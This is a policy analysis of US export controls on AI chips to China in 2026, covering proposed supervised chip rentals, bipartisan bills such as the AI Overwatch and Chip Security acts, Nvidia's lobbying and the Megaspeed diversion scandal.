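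The next step would be a short supervised rental. BIS could license one Chinese developer to use a fixed number of chips in an American-run data centre for 90 days, with an agreed auditor reading the usage records. If the developer broke the terms, the operator could end its access the same day. The United States would have lost no chips, though the developer might keep any models it had trained.

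A small cluster under joint inspection would test more. Suppose BIS licensed 512 H200s for one data centre in China:

- They would fill 64 servers, at a cost of about $26 million if each server cost $400,000.
- Their combined TPP would be 8.1 million, about two-thirds of the threshold in the remote-access rule.
- Running all year at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 6% of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for models.

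American inspectors could visit without notice, count the servers and compare customer records with the usage logs. Chinese engineers could take some of the chips apart to look for back doors. If China refused a visit, the United States could stop the next delivery. By then it would have lost control of chips amounting to about 0.02% of the compute already available to China.

Such a trial would be a good test of the checks, such as whether inspectors get in and whether an auditor can see enough, but it would provide little evidence about trust because 512 chips are too few to be worth cheating for. A later stage would need enough chips to make cheating tempting, and would be harder to reverse.

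High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines are the worst items to offer early. The memory would go into Chinese AI chips that no American licence covers. A chipmaking machine can run for decades, and Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned from using it even after a later ban.

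## Why the controls keep support from both US parties

Congress is moving toward tighter controls and could block any exchange of chips for security commitments, even a trial with 512 H200s. Most Republicans and most Democrats want to keep the most powerful AI chips, currently Nvidia's Blackwell generation, away from companies based in China. They agree less about older chips such as the H200, how hard to press the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines, and whether to overrule a president who wants a deal.

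Bills that deal only with chips have won large majorities. In January 2026, 369 of the 391 House members who voted on the Remote Access Security Act supported it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2 the same month and, according to Roll Call, a chip-tracking bill by 42 to 0 in March. Other defence questions divided the parties sharply. In July the House passed its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, by only 216 to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran.

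### Different reasons for the same vote

Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the Overwatch Act, describes an arms race whose winner will have global military superiority. In a press release carried in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), he promises continued American "dominance". John Moolenaar, also a Republican, adds a human rights concern, arguing in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) that Chinese AI serves surveillance as well as the military.

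The case for the controls made by Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, starts with companies and the officials who regulate them. In her opening statement at a hearing on 3 December, she asked how Jensen Huang had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also wants to rein in AI development generally, a goal Banks does not share. Other Democrats, including Senate leader Chuck Schumer, object mainly to President Trump trading controls away.

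Some Republicans also distrust large companies. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked at the same hearing whether "supposedly American companies" could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Other members care most about American buyers, who compete with Chinese ones for scarce chips, and about the businesses and jobs that depend on those buyers.

These people could easily disagree about which sales are acceptable, but refusing to sell satisfies all of them. The H200 rule capped exports to China for the benefit of American buyers, but it relied mostly on signed statements to address the military concern. Its 25% duty also gave critics of the president's deals a new objection.

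### Who wants looser controls

Nvidia has led the opposition, arguing that sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang has also said that leaving China would surrender the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese products that can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do. He has called fears of military use overblown, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, which cites the New York Times. Nvidia has told reporters that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, which may be true of direct sales, but Georgetown researchers found American AI chips in Chinese military purchase records from 2020.

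Several officials in the Trump administration have also favoured selling older chips. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI in 2025, argued that such sales would take customers from Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made similar arguments about dependence and market share. In August 2025, Trump suggested he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell chip to China.

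The technology industry is divided, but most of its organised lobbying is against new restrictions. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the chip-tracking bill, arguing that even the impression of more government control would make foreign customers distrust American products. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was an exception. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported a bill to give American buyers priority, which would have helped both companies get chips.

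The Dutch government has objected to the bill on chipmaking machines because ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines, expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

### The GAIN AI Act and its defeat in 2025

Five bills show how far Congress will go:

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Position on 9 December 2026 | Room for conditional sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 | Yes, after American buyers had been served |
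| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R) | Passed the House, not the Senate | Yes, BIS would set the terms |
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks (R), Warren (D), Mast (R) | In the House's final defence bill | For older chips only, for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Cotton (R), Foster (D) | In the House's final defence bill | Yes, it adds tracking but does not bar sales |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D), Risch (R), Kim (D) | In the House's final defence bill | Some, through licences to service machines |

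The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other arms-embargoed countries. If no American company wanted the chips, Nvidia could still have applied to sell them to China.

In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defence bill, which included GAIN. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes how Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to have GAIN removed. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In early December negotiators from the two chambers left GAIN out of the final bill, and on 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

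GAIN's supporters failed to get it enacted, but they got some of what they wanted in January, when BIS wrote similar protections for American buyers into the H200 rule, as Banks's office points out. Unlike with a statute, BIS can withdraw those protections without asking Congress.

House Republicans responded to the H200 decision within days. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the Overwatch Act to give Congress a review of chip exports like the one it has for arms sales, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The bill, formally the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025), had seven original sponsors, all Republicans. On the same day, 18 December, a group of Democrats backed their own bill, the *Restoring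 Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (2025).

Both bills combined restrictions on countries of concern with easier exports to approved American companies abroad. Democrats later cosponsored Mast's bill, including Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In April, three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

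### What the Overwatch Act would change

The bill divides chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell the faster ones to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. It could still license the slower ones after a review. Mast offered a detailed version in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Applied to familiar chips, it gives these results:

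| Chip | TPP | Treatment under the June text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | BIS could license it after a review, because its fast memory brings it under the bill |
| H200 | 15,832 | BIS could license it after a review |
| MI325X | 20,919 | BIS could license it after a review |
| B200 | 36,000 | BIS would have to refuse |
| A new data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of at least 4,800 | 4,800 or more | BIS would have to refuse |

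The ceiling of 21,000 matches the one in BIS's H200 rule. The clause on new chips would be a real change, because it would stop Nvidia from designing another fast chip to fit just below that ceiling. The clause would cover a weakened Blackwell unless Nvidia made it very weak.

The bill covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. It therefore excludes the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other machines. Ukrainian investigators found one in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026. Existing law forbids exports to Russia for military use, but resellers also sold the device. Some critics of Nvidia cite the Russian weapons as a reason for tighter controls, though this bill would not affect them.

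The June text set conditions for the slower chips that were nearly impossible to meet. BIS would have had to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensured the buyer did not and would not help Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber work, even indirectly. No method available in 2026 can prove this, least of all for a company that publishes its models. BIS would also have had to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power.

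The same text would have cancelled every existing licence for these chips, including those for the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May. BIS would then have refused all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Secretary gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text set no deadline for the strategy, so the secretary could have shortened or prolonged the freeze by choosing when to submit it.

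The version in the final defence bill looks softer. According to Banks's summary, BIS must certify that sales of less advanced chips will not hurt American supply, break existing rules on buyers and uses, or give unauthorised users remote access. BIS already says it applies much the same conditions to the H200. The summary omits the cancellation of licences and the freeze. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) gave the same description in July, four months before Nvidia's troubles became a national scandal. If the summaries are complete, the sponsors gave up an almost total ban on chip sales early and kept the part aimed at Blackwell.

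The mandatory refusals would last at least 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, they could end in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. The B200 would then be roughly three and a half years old. The June text had no expiry date for the refusals and no presidential waiver, although BIS could have raised the speed limits after a couple of years if other departments agreed.

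### Rented chips, tracking and machines

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate rented compute directly. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, which export controls cannot easily prevent.

Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, have proposed requiring American cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers are using their data centres to train AI models. Gottheimer says this would give American companies legal clarity, while Moolenaar stresses that China will "buy what it can and steal the rest". Both bills leave room to license Chinese customers. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a news summary based partly on Bloomberg's reporting, says the final Overwatch Act also includes language on remote access that Senator Dave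 McCormick supported.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the United States. The version Roll Call described in September would have required exporters to put location tracking on advanced chips and report diversion or tampering. The final version appears to allow inventory monitoring as an alternative. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, its Republican sponsor, says he has warned the administration about smuggling and remote access from the start. The bill is compatible with either blocking sales or allowing them with conditions, since BIS needs to know where chips are in both cases.

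The MATCH Act would push allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines. Commerce and State officials would first negotiate with those governments, which would have 150 days to match the US controls. If they did not, US licensing rules would apply to their companies' machines. Negotiators softened the bill's earlier ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so ASML could ask for American permission to service them. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the change could help Chinese factories a lot if BIS grants permission readily.

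### The Megaspeed case

The politics shifted abruptly in November 2026, when Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer that investigators suspect of diverting chips. He returned before the end of the month. The personal scandal made it much harder for Congress to avoid the two questions that matter for policy: whether Nvidia ignored signs of diversion and whether the government failed to stop it.

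| Claim | What supported it in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China | Huang told senators he believed it |
| A Chinese chief executive worked with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology | A federal indictment alleges it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| The former Megaspeed executive has ties to Chinese intelligence | US officials reportedly suspect it |
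| Nvidia knowingly broke export law | Some senators suspect it, and Huang says the company complied |

No court has ruled on the allegations in the indictment, and a conviction would not prove that Nvidia knew about the diversion.

Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025, he had told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. His Senate testimony confirmed that smuggling happens, but he did not estimate how many chips are involved.

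Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed bad actors in a complicated supply chain for chips reaching China. His explanation is plausible because Nvidia often sells to server makers, which then sell to others, but it also supports the argument for tracking chips after the first sale. Senators from both parties were unconvinced that Nvidia had known so little, according to Touchberry (2026), in *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports*.

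The White House had been friendlier. Huang disclosed at the hearing that he received two calls from Trump while out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The Republican-led committee nevertheless authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Demanding testimony from a cabinet member of their own party is riskier for Republicans than criticising China, so the subpoena is better evidence of their discontent than most of the speeches.

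### How the bills got into the defence act

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so members attach other measures to it that might not get a vote on their own. The final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, also covers water projects and forest management, so a member who votes for it may care mostly about a harbour project.

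The defence bill is a good way to pass chip controls, but votes on it are a poor measure of support for them. The near-tie in the House in July did not mean that half its members opposed tighter controls, and a large majority for the bill in December would not mean that everyone who voted for it liked them. Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's version in July over the Iran war, even though their leaders wanted its chip measures.

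Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include the chip-tracking bill before the elections. The package then needed approval from Scott, whose committee has authority over export controls. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the Huang hearing. By 9 December the Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH acts were all in the House's final text. Congress had not yet voted on it, though The Business Times expected it to pass within days.

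Scott approved the bills before Huang testified in public, though news reports credited the hearing with putting them on a fast track. Senators had also planned to attach all three in July. Negotiators had removed GAIN a year earlier, but the weeks of scandal before the hearing probably made these bills harder to remove.

### Why loosening costs more than it gains

Few members of Congress have many voters whose jobs depend on chip sales to China. Nvidia employed about 36,000 people worldwide in early 2025, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Soybean farmers, by contrast, live in many states and notice quickly when China stops buying. A president negotiating with Beijing can therefore find more political support for a deal to sell China crops than for the chip sales that might help secure that deal.

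Senators also risk more blame for supporting a sale than for opposing one. If a chip whose sale they supported turns up in a weapons laboratory, an opponent can use it in an advertisement. They will rarely have to answer for software that a Chinese company never wrote for lack of chips. Warren told the hearing that she had not met one American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. That is a sweeping claim, but few politicians would want to argue in favor of such use.

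Public opinion of China makes it somewhat safer politically for members of Congress to support the controls. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 77% of American adults had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81% a year earlier. Asked whether China was an enemy, a competitor or a partner of the United States, 33% chose enemy, down from 42%, and Republicans were more likely to do so than Democrats. Neither question mentioned chips, and someone can dislike China's government and still want Nvidia to sell there. Hostility was also falling while Congress was preparing tougher bills, so the bills don't seem to have been a response to pressure from voters.

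Companies still have a financial reason to lobby for looser controls. Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October 2026, or about $5 million every five hours, which is as much as Banks says it spent on lobbying. But in the previous quarter H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia can do without sales that small, and by December Huang, its chief executive, had more urgent problems in Washington. At the hearing, Banks complained that Huang had fought his bill in 2025 but now said he was for it.

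### How Congress can bind a president

A statute that requires BIS to refuse Blackwell sales would leave a president with little to offer Beijing in that area. Trump could ask Congress to change the law, or wait for the restriction to expire. If he vetoed the defence bill, Congress could override him with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House with well over 290 votes, but its supporters weren't voting to override a veto.

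Congress has placed a similar limit on Trump before. In 2017 it passed a law that required him to submit any significant easing of sanctions on Russia for congressional review. The House voted 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. Trump objected to the law but signed it, since a veto would almost certainly have failed.

The review that Mast proposed for less advanced chips is much weaker. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, supports it as an extension of the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. In the June version, it would have worked like this:

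1. BIS sends two congressional committees the application, the buyer's name, the quantity and the licence conditions.
2. It waits 30 days, or 60 if it sends them during the summer recess.
3. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution within that time.

A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The president has ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so both chambers would have to act within about two weeks to leave time for an override. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed several against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including bombs for the Saudi air force, and Trump vetoed them all. Given that record, Congress is unlikely to stop a sale of 10,000 H200s to ByteDance.

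The Senate's April version included the certification and the waiting period but no resolution of disapproval. Even so, if committees had received the H200 buyers' names a month before BIS approved the sales, someone might have visited their offices in time and found them empty. Publicity can stop a doubtful sale without a vote, though that depends on members who are willing to embarrass an administration of their own party.

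Several concessions have survived congressional opposition, including case-by-case review of H200 sales and large-scale chip rentals, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and ASML's ability to keep servicing machines in China. The administration made most of these concessions on its own, and negotiators made the one on servicing in private. No member of Congress had to vote publicly for selling or renting chips to China, or for allowing machines there to be serviced.

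### Whether the consensus is shallow

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act is the best evidence that support for the controls is shallow. The act had sponsors from both parties and had passed the Senate as part of the defence bill, but a company and the White House got it removed in a few weeks. Members of Congress who had said chips were a matter of national survival then voted for the defence bill without it.

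Banks describes the Overwatch Act as putting Trump's policy into law, which lets Republicans support it without opposing the president. The Act mostly forbids sales that BIS already refuses, and it still allows the H200 licences that many members have criticised. Talking Points Memo raised the possibility of a veto-proof majority for tighter controls. But Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, said his party's interest might fade if Trump applied pressure, though he expected Warren and some Republicans to persist.

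Still, the scandal only partly explains the 2026 reversal, because a majority for the controls already existed. The House vote on remote access, both committee votes and the July plan for the defence bill all came before Huang's resignation. By then, Democrats had also decided to join Mast's bill instead of insisting on their own. The scandal weakened Nvidia and gave the party leaders less reason to do it a favour.

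Support from both parties is therefore strong for the controls on Blackwell and much weaker for those on the H200. In 2025 a few leaders could override what most members wanted because the decision was made in a private negotiation over a large bill. They could do so again when the 18 months run out. The votes so far don't show what members would do if keeping the controls meant another shortage of magnets at American car factories, or if Trump asked them to approve older chips in return for a safety agreement with China.
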